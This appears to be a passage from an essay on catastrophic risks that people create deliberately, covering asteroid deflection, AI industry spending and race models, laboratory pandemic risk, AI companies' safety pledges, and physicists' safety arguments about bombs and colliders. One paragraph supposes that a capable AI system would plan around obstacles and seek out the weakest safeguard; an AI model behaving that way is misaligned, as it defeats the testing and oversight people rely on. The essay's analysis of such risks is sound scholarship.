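An effort to make people safer can also add a danger. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that preparing to deflect asteroids might be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. They put the chance of an impact that would disrupt civilisation at one in a few thousand over the next century. They supported a $300 million telescope survey to find such objects, but thought it unwise to develop a way to deflect asteroids before anyone had found one that needed deflecting.

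Sagan and Ostro reasoned that a country able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. They accepted that this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometre across that cross the Earth's orbit, and only about one of these a century would pass close enough for somebody to divert it into the Earth. Sagan and Ostro estimated that there were about 2,000 in all. By the same proportion, a complete catalogue would include one that passed close enough every five years, so even the survey would make an attack easier.

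We can work out how likely misuse would have to be for deflection technology to increase the overall risk. The formula used so far assumes no risk if nobody builds the machine, but impacts also happen naturally, so we have to compare the risk with the technology to the risk without it. Suppose the natural risk is 1 in 5,000 a century and deflection would stop every natural impact. Building the technology early then makes people safer only if the chance of somebody causing an impact, on purpose or by mistake, is below 1 in 5,000 a century, or about 1 in 500,000 a year.

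Sagan and Ostro thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than the natural risk. They pointed out that in 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of what Germans would need to survive, and they doubted that the threat of retaliation would have stopped him. Humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting, because a survey would probably give many decades of warning. The argument for waiting is weaker for comets from far beyond the planets, which might give only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against those comets would be more than civilisation could afford and would bring unacceptable risks of its own.

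Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* traces this "deflection dilemma" to an article Sagan wrote in 1992. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, from the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, finds the idea in the aerospace writer Dandridge Cole's work from the early 1960s. It also argues that Sagan overstated the danger.

One of its replies is that aiming an asteroid at the Earth is much harder than deflecting it, because an attacker has to hit one small target and keep correcting the course, while a defender only has to make it miss. The asteroid would also take a long time to arrive. Even at 240,000 miles an hour, it would need more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars, and the defenders could use that time to push it away again. Founders Pledge adds that states want reusable weapons that spare their own territory, and that a group wishing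 to kill as many people as possible could make a biological weapon for far less money.

These are good reasons to expect that nobody will attack the Earth with an asteroid. They are a weaker reply to Sagan and Ostro, whose argument requires only that the chance of misuse exceed 1 in 5,000 a century. Founders Pledge thinks it unlikely that anyone will develop asteroid weapons but gives no number to compare with that threshold, and it says the danger may rise if people settle other parts of the solar system. Several of its arguments are also about what an attacker would want, so they don't apply to accidents, such as a mining company losing control of an asteroid it was moving. Toby Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

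Astronomers also know more about the natural risk than they did in 1994. Byers and Boley (2023) report in *Planetary Defence* that astronomers have probably found well over 90% of nearby objects at least a kilometre wide. If none of those is on course to hit the Earth, less than a tenth of the original risk remains. Building deflection technology before a threat appears then makes global catastrophe less likely only if the chance of misuse is below about 1 in 50,000 a century. The case for building it early now rests more on smaller asteroids. Astronomers have found only about 30% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre across, and one big enough to devastate a region hits the Earth about every 30,000 years. Governments have begun developing the technology without waiting for a threatening object, and NASA deliberately changed an asteroid's orbit in its 2022 DART test.

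### How large is the AI effort?

Several AI companies say they are trying to build the machines that the argument is about. In its charter, OpenAI states its goal as artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity, and defines such intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Meta says it wants to give everyone a "personal superintelligence". Neither company is trying to cause a catastrophe. Their stated goals are better evidence of what they are trying to build than of how soon they will succeed, because both companies have reason to impress investors.

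Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, or about $2 billion a day, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. According to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, the four companies spent $496.7 billion in the first nine months of the year, nearly as much as the $498 billion in cash their businesses brought in. Fitzgerald's total for the same months is over $515 billion.

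Not all of this spending goes towards building superhuman AI. Capital spending also pays for things like Amazon's warehouses, and many of the new data centres will run existing products for paying customers. But the total leaves out researchers' salaries and every other company, including SpaceX, which planned to invest $88.1 billion this year. It also doesn't show how many separate groups are close to succeeding, which affects the risk too. Even if only a tenth of the money went towards more capable machines, that would be more than $70 billion in a year. Russell's replies about Mars and black holes contrast superhuman AI with things that nobody is trying to bring about, and spending on this scale supports that contrast.

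The spending on AI may not last. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports, citing the Financial Times, that the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their quarterly results. Three of the four big spenders paid out more cash than they took in. Yet LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the big data-centre companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. If investors lose patience, superhuman AI will become less likely in the next few years. It would not necessarily be less dangerous once built, but people would have more time to find out how dangerous it is.

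## Does it matter how many groups are trying, and whether they compete?

Small risks add up across groups just as they do across years. If each of 20 groups has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. We therefore learn little about the risk from a whole field by knowing that one laboratory is 99% safe.

Groups that copy one another's designs and rely on the same tests do not have independent chances of causing a catastrophe. In the extreme case, all 20 use one design with a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, so either all of them fail or none does, and the chance of catastrophe is 1%. If half of each group's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total is about 10%. However the groups' risks are related, the total can't be lower than 1% or higher than 20%, the sum of the separate chances.

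Shared flaws are worse, however, if the world could recover from one accident but not from 20 at once. The probability that all 20 groups fail is 1 in 10^40 if their chances are independent, but 1 in 100 if they share a single design.

The groups' chances are also linked if nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case each group has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. Each group's risk is again 1%, but the total risk for 20 groups is 8.8%. Each group that finishes safely makes it more likely that the technology is harmless. After ten have done so, the next group's risk is about 0.4%, whereas it would still be 1% if the risks were known and independent.

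### When the most optimistic group decides

Having many groups causes trouble even if they all want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several groups, any of which could carry out a project alone. The project has some true value for the world, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each group estimates this value with a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

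Suppose an action's true value is −1, and each group goes ahead if its own estimate of that value is positive. If the groups' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single group wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. The chance rises even though the groups are neither selfish nor biased on average, because the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

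One of their examples is the wild rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

The curse matters for the argument from improbability because people disagree about the probability. If nine companies think a machine is too dangerous to build and a tenth thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, the tenth company acts on its own estimate and builds it. Polling the companies later might not reveal the problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that groups that judge a project harmful may never develop the ability to carry it out, so those who have the ability tend to be the optimists.

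A group can correct for the curse without talking to anyone by asking what the project is probably worth if every other group has decided against it. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, a group should act only if its estimate of the project's value is above 0.54 when there are two groups, or above 1 when there are four. Groups that can communicate may share their evidence or take a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following year.

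Bostrom and his co-authors concede that deferring to the group might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this historical record to argue against deferring to the group. But successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones. The argument is also weaker for building something that might kill everyone than for leaking a document, because people can often repair ordinary mistakes, but nobody would be left to repair or look back on one that ended humanity.

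### A race to be first

Companies and governments also want to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

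A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. It is easiest to work out when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams have the same safety level s and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount ε, that team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

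s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises because a team that will probably lose has less reason to care how dangerous its own AI would be. If µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, for a bitter race where skill matters less (e = 1, µ = 2) and a milder race where skill matters more (e = 0.5, µ = 5).

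| What each team knows | Bitter race, two teams | Bitter race, five teams | Milder race, two teams | Milder race, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In these cases, the race is more dangerous when teams know more. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks. In the milder race, the winner among five teams is unlikely to be weak, so adding teams lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

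Disaster is sometimes less likely with public information than with private information. If µ and e are both 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities have a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 78% if each knows only its own. Secrecy is therefore not a general remedy, and Armstrong and colleagues add that it can undermine the trust that agreements need.

### What the race model takes for granted

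These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. A sceptic would reject that assumption because it presupposes how dangerous a finished machine would be. But a less dangerous machine does not always make the race safer. In the bitter race between two teams, when neither knows its own capability or the other's, both take complete precautions and the risk is zero. If a team without precautions instead has only a 10% chance of causing a disaster, both teams take no precautions and the risk rises to 10%.

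The teams drop their precautions because they now have less to fear from winning carelessly. They would do the same if they merely believed the danger was 10%. If carelessness in fact always led to disaster, this mistaken belief would lead them to drop their precautions, and disaster would be certain.

The level of enmity between teams, e, matters just as much. For a disaster that kills everyone, an enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as human extinction. Few executives would agree with that, and a lower e leads to more precautions. But executives may still act as though e were high if they doubt that a disaster would follow, or if they expect a rival's machine to give the rival lasting power over them.

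The model also assumes that precautions never help a team to win. If customers preferred safer products so strongly that precautions raised a team's score, every team would choose complete safety. Airlines compete for passengers, yet serious accidents are very rare, partly because of regulators and partly because an airline with a bad safety record loses customers.

Competition is less likely to have this effect on global catastrophes. Passengers hear about crashes, but someone choosing between two AI systems cannot tell whether either has a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Most of the people harmed would not be customers of the company responsible. Rival companies do have one reason to care about each other's safety, since an accident at one can damage the whole industry, as Chernobyl did.

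### Nature and opponents

Rivals respond to what a group does, but they do not usually want a disaster. Terrorists may want one, and this changes how people should defend themselves. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares protecting sites against chance with protecting them against an opponent who chooses where to strike. The best policy against chance is to concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good, while the best policy against an opponent is to spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

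An invented example with two ports shows why. An unprotected strike would kill 100 people at the first port and 80 at the second. A government has ten units of protection to divide between the ports. Each unit placed at the first port would save six lives in a strike there, and each unit placed at the second would save four.

| How the government divides its ten units | Deaths if the first port is struck | Deaths if the second port is struck | Average if a storm is equally likely to strike either | Deaths if an attacker chooses |
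|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten to the first port | 40 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Six to the first, four to the second | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Giving everything to the first port is best against storms, because defences do not change where a storm hits. But an attacker moves to the second port when the first is better protected, so the chance of an attack on each port depends on the defences. The government therefore cannot estimate that chance from past attacks the way it might estimate the chance of a storm from weather records.

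An ordinary software fault is more like the storm. An AI system that plans its way around obstacles, as Russell fears a very capable one would, is more like the attacker, because it would look for the weakest safeguard. A low failure rate in random tests would then be poor evidence of safety. People disagree about whether an AI system would behave this way, so engineers can use the comparison to decide what to test for, but not to estimate how likely they are to find it.

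### One in a thousand years or one in 33 billion

Researchers have tried to estimate the size of a danger that many groups create by accident. Some laboratories have altered influenza viruses to learn how a pandemic might begin, and an infected worker could start one. In 2014 the American government paused new funding for such work on influenza and two other kinds of virus. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and roughly estimated the risk.

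One estimate starts from four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous agents in the United States, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Multiplying this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread around the world gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work. The same estimate puts the expected loss at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, depending mainly on how deadly the virus is.

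The virologist Ron Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same accident record to estimate that an infection in his own Rotterdam laboratory would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. That is at least three million times less often than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate for starting a pandemic.

Fouchier noted that none of the four infections involved a virus, so he took the rate for viruses to be less than one in 2,044 laboratory-years, or one in 70,000 worker-years. He then divided the chance of infection by ten for his laboratory's special equipment and training, by about three for vaccination, and by five for antiviral drugs. He lowered the chance of an infection spreading 100-fold because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, lowered it another 100-fold for quarantine, and halved it because the altered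 viruses probably spread less well between people.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's estimate. Finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/2,044, or 0.15%, which is not much below the 0.2% they had used. They called the factor of ten for equipment and training arbitrary and said no data supported the factor of 100 for quarantine. They thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. The accident record also came partly from workers who already had such protection, so Fouchier counted some of the benefit twice.

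The most important objection is that the safeguards can fail together. Nobody will quarantine or treat a worker whose infection goes unnoticed. If 10% of infections go unnoticed, quarantine and treatment cannot reduce the chance of spread by more than a factor of ten, however well they work on the other 90%. Fouchier credits them with a factor of 10,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby also describe three American incidents in which staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they believed the material was safe. Even the best equipment in that laboratory would not have protected workers elsewhere.

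Fouchier is right that a specially built laboratory should be safer than the average one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that an assessment should take this into account. Natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, so even by his critics' figures, a single laboratory is much less likely than nature to cause the next one. But his figure of once in 33 billion years holds only if every safeguard works almost independently of the others, and he had little evidence for that.

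The number of laboratories matters too. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working in 2017 on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals. If each has the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years is about 1.4% to 13%. If 13 of them are as safe as Fouchier says his is and the other has a 0.1% risk each year, almost all the risk comes from that one laboratory.

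A later study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidents in all such research in the United States have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that three quarters of the work happens in other countries. This gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Even the lower end is above the British nuclear industry's limit of one in 10,000 for the risk of a single death.

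*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) argues that such experiments are justified only if their benefits outweigh the risks and no safer method could provide those benefits. Officials can apply the second condition without settling who is right about the probability.

A policy dated July 2026 ends American federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". An independent body will review projects that might fall under the ban, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that the policy could be too loose or too strict, and reports that controlling privately funded research would need new legislation from Congress. A funding rule can therefore make most American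 laboratories safer and still leave the decision about whether to do dangerous research to whichever private or foreign group is most optimistic.

### Rivalry and AI companies' promises

AI companies have made safety promises that openly depend on their rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

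This resembles the race model with public information, in which the leading team takes complete precautions only if it is far enough ahead. Anthropic can reply that only the winner's precautions matter, so a careful company that stops may only let a careless one take the lead. That reasoning is sound if the company is more careful than the one that would overtake it, but every competitor can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them stops. The policy change also does not show that Anthropic's everyday precautions weakened, since the same revision introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

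Rivalry can also encourage caution, as it did in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its competitors did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August, so a company in a race can pause some of its work without an agreement.

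Outside evaluators cost a company much less than a long pause, which may be why its rival quickly matched the offer. Slowing down is harder to agree on. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that three days after Amodei's call, Meta's chief executive implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although his own company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. If he and Amodei continue to disagree, Meta could act on its own lower estimate of the danger and keep going even if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down.

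## What happened when physicists asked whether an experiment could destroy the Earth?

Unlike AI companies that disagree about how dangerous their machines are, physicists have sometimes had a calculation to settle whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. They have asked whether the first atomic bomb could set fire to the air, whether a particle collider on Long Island could convert the Earth into an exotic kind of matter, and whether a larger collider near Geneva could make a black hole that swallows the planet. Each time they concluded, for good reasons, that it could not, but some of the probabilities people attached to those reasons were wrong or meaningless.

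### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb, and one of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. Their positive charges repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires enormous heat. If a bomb heated some of the air enough to start fusion, the energy released might make the surrounding air fuse too, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned. The physicists also worried about the hydrogen in seawater.

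Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to Michigan to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe stayed behind and worked on the problem. According to Nautilus, he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Bethe told Horgan in a 1991 interview, included in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller was soon convinced.

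Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller argument in a classified report, LA-602, dated 1946. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain the argument in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. A nuclear fire can spread only if the air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Fusion first heats the nuclei, which pass some of their energy to the much lighter electrons. The electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and because air is transparent to X-rays, that energy escapes instead of heating more air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated how fast the air would gain and lose energy at a range of temperatures, and called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". A fire goes out if the factor is above 1. The factor fell as the temperature rose, but it stayed above 1.

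Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nuclei fuse whenever they touch, however slowly they are moving. They also assumed that every reaction releases as much energy as the most dangerous one. This is a good way to argue for safety, because if air is less reactive than they assumed, the real margin is wider. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction in the 1950s and found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

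A larger fireball would also lose energy to light, which would pick up energy from the hot electrons as it crossed the fireball. Physicists call the underlying process Compton scattering, after Arthur Compton, whom Oppenheimer had gone to warn.

LA-602 was still not quite a proof. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also warned that even a fire that went out after a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through its shock and radioactivity. Later accounts left out these reservations. Time's *The Work of Many Men* quotes a claim that Konopinski had proved that such a reaction "could not spread under any circumstances".

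The physicists had to rely on theory because they knew of nothing in the Earth's past that had heated air so much. Their concern outlasted the first test, in July 1945. That bomb was equivalent to about 20 kilotons of TNT. The largest ever exploded, a Soviet bomb in 1961, was about 2,500 times as powerful, at 50 megatons. Wiescher and Langanke report that the estimated safety margin shrank as the bombs grew, which was one reason for the measurements at Oak Ridge.

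### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the key passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was "more than approximately three in one million", but that calculation showed it was slightly less.

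About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Someone who counted only those people could defend taking that risk to avoid losing the war to a Nazi bomb. But Buck also reports Compton saying that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity, which sounds as though he would accept no risk at all.

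The source of Compton's figure is unclear. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds no probability in LA-602 and no basis for calculating one. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through a colleague. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Bethe had already rejected the figure in print, after a professor of radiation physics revived the fear in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1975. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities," he replied, "it is simply impossible."

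Compton may never have given Buck the figure. Bethe thought that she had completely misunderstood him, and Philip Ball wonders in Nautilus how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's remarks repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks it likelier that Compton did say it, because he would have wanted to correct a published claim that he had gambled with humanity's future, and as far as Kent knows, he never tried. Later writers have added to the confusion. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, and some AI researchers now use "Compton constant" to mean the chance of losing control of a very advanced AI.

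If Bethe was right, the energy balance ruled out a fire, and the figure of three in a million could at most have described someone's doubt about the physics, not anything about the atmosphere. Nobody at Los Alamos seems to have estimated that doubt.

### Strange matter on Long Island

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it would make strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain smaller particles called up quarks and down quarks, and strange matter would also contain strange quarks. Physicists have suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter. If so, a small lump of it, called a strangelet, might convert the nuclei it met into more strange matter until nothing was left of the Earth.

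Kent writes that this could happen only if strange matter were stable, strangelets could carry a negative charge, and RHIC could make negative ones. A negative strangelet would then have to survive the collisions that slowed it down and start fusing with nuclei. The charge matters because nuclei are positive, so they would be drawn to a negative strangelet but repelled by a positive one, which would stop growing. Kent reports that physicists generally find the theoretical case against stable strange matter, negative strangelets and their production at RHIC convincing.

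Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Besides theory, both used a version of what physicists call the cosmic-ray argument, which Hut and Rees had applied in 1983 to another imagined disaster. It runs as follows:

1. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking planets, moons and stars for billions of years.
2. Some of these collisions are at least as energetic as those in a collider.
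3. If such a collision could make something that destroys a planet or a star, it would have done so many times.
4. The Moon and the stars are still there.
5. The collider is therefore very unlikely to make anything of the kind.

A cosmic ray has to be extremely energetic to match a collider. When two beams meet head-on, all their energy can go into making new particles, but when a cosmic ray hits an atom at rest, most of its energy goes into moving the debris forward. If a proton of energy E strikes another at rest, the energy available to make new particles is about √(2Emc²), where mc² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. The Geneva collider was designed for 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), and a cosmic ray needs about 100,000 TeV to equal that. Such rays are rare, but there has been enough time for many to arrive.

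The calculation that limits natural extinction risk also applies to colliders. Suppose nature has already done the equivalent of a collider's whole programme N times without disaster. If we rule out having survived through luck rarer than one in ten, each programme's chance of causing disaster must be below about 2.3/N. That is at most 1 in 430,000 if there have been a million natural programmes, and at most 1 in 430 billion if there have been a trillion. Nature could no longer make a reactor like the first one in Chicago, but a collider mostly repeats what cosmic rays do all the time, so the deliberate effort adds very little risk, however many people and however much money it involves.

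The argument has a gap, however, because a cosmic ray throws its debris forward at high speed, while a collider can leave debris almost at rest. A fast strangelet might break up when it hit the Moon, where a slow one would survive. *Probing the Improbable* explains that Dar and two colleagues dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow the resulting strangelets, and forming stars would absorb them. The strangelets would then destroy the stars, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how often this can happen.

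### "A comfortable margin of error"

In the other review, Busza and three colleagues used the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years to calculate three upper limits on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years. Each limit depends on what they assumed about how strangelets form. The table gives the figures from the corrected 2015 version of Kent's paper, which are based on six billion people being at risk.

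| Assumptions | Limit in the first version | Limit in the second version | Expected deaths at the second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case I | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Case II | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Case III | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that cases II and III still left "a comfortable margin of error". But a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing six billion people has an expected loss of 600,000 lives. Kent suspects Busza and colleagues were confused, since no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a number.

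Dar and colleagues had a much lower limit, 1 in 50 million over the ten years, but they also misread it. They said the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Their limit is 1 in 500 million a year, which over 500 million years would allow a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

After Kent complained, Busza and colleagues removed their reassuring remarks about the limits. They also refined the calculation, which made each limit ten times lower, and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They now stressed that the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves. Kent accepts that this may be defensible, but the public had heard a different argument. He understood that the American government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version, and in April 2003 he found that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it.

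Kent's criticism shows that the Moon's survival was not enough to reassure anyone who weighed the limits against the number of people at risk. It does not show that RHIC was dangerous, because all these figures are upper limits rather than estimates.

Kent's own standard is extremely strict. He argues that, to be consistent with how regulators treat radiation, a collider's chance of causing a catastrophe should be no higher than about 10^-15 a year, even if future generations are ignored. With six billion people alive, that is one expected death every 170,000 years. The limit from Dar and colleagues is two million times higher, so a laboratory that had to meet Kent's standard would need theory as well as the astronomical record. It is easier to accept his proposal that people agree on an acceptable limit well before an experiment, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment.

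In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument for safety had not accounted for survivorship: people can only observe a past in which their planet was not destroyed. This matters for vacuum decay, which Hut and Rees had considered, in which a bubble of altered space spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for survivorship using the age of the Earth. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that accelerators have less than a one in a trillion chance of causing such a disaster each year. Thomas, who rejects corrections for survivorship, would presumably say that the original argument did not need correcting.

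### Black holes near Geneva

When people asked in 1999 whether a collider could make a black hole, physicists answered that no machine in the foreseeable future would have enough energy. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the law professor Johnson (2017), recounts how this answer turned out to be too confident. Gravity between particles is so weak that, on the usual theory, making a black hole would take about a million billion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was building near Geneva. But a theory proposed in 1998 gave space extra dimensions that only gravity can enter. With n extra dimensions, gravity at very short distances grows as 1/r^(2+n) instead of 1/r², so it could be far stronger up close than anyone had measured. In 2001 two teams showed that, if this theory was right, the LHC might make microscopic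 black holes.

The idea excited the physicists, because they expected the black holes to vanish at once. Stephen Hawking had predicted that black holes radiate energy, and one this small would evaporate in about 10^-26 seconds. A 2003 CERN safety report relied on this prediction, but nobody had observed Hawking radiation, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. Peskin (2008), in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, still considers the theoretical evidence very strong. Many different calculations predict the radiation, and a model without it violates a principle of relativity that experiments have confirmed at the LHC's energies.

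If black holes did not evaporate, the cosmic-ray argument would not be enough to rule out a disaster, because the Earth could have survived billions of years of fast black holes and still be vulnerable to a single slow one. Peskin describes a "slippery" black hole with no electric charge and a radius one thousandth that of an atomic nucleus. If a cosmic ray made one, it would pass through the whole Earth at nearly the speed of light, barely touching anything, but one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay inside the planet and grow.

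CERN commissioned further work, and in 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a series of arguments in response. The first was that rapid evaporation follows from several different theories. The second was that most black holes from the LHC would not be slippery. Collisions between quarks would usually give a black hole an electric charge, and a charged black hole stops within tens of metres of rock even if it starts at nearly the speed of light. It could become slippery only by losing its charge through a process closely related to Hawking radiation. Without that radiation, the black holes should stay charged, so cosmic rays would already have left plenty of them inside the Earth.

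The last layer of the argument covers the case in which all this is wrong and the black holes are stable and can pass through the Earth without stopping. Giddings and Mangano looked for objects dense enough to stop such black holes. White dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, are about a billion times denser than rock, and neutron stars are about a million billion times denser. Cosmic rays hit both kinds of star, and some of these stars are more than a billion years old.

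They then calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow. On some versions of the theory, it would take 100 billion years to consume the Earth, far longer than the Sun will last. On others, it might take only thousands of years, but such a black hole would destroy a white dwarf about 10,000 times faster, within about a year, and a neutron star would also collapse very quickly. Any black hole able to threaten the Earth would therefore already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

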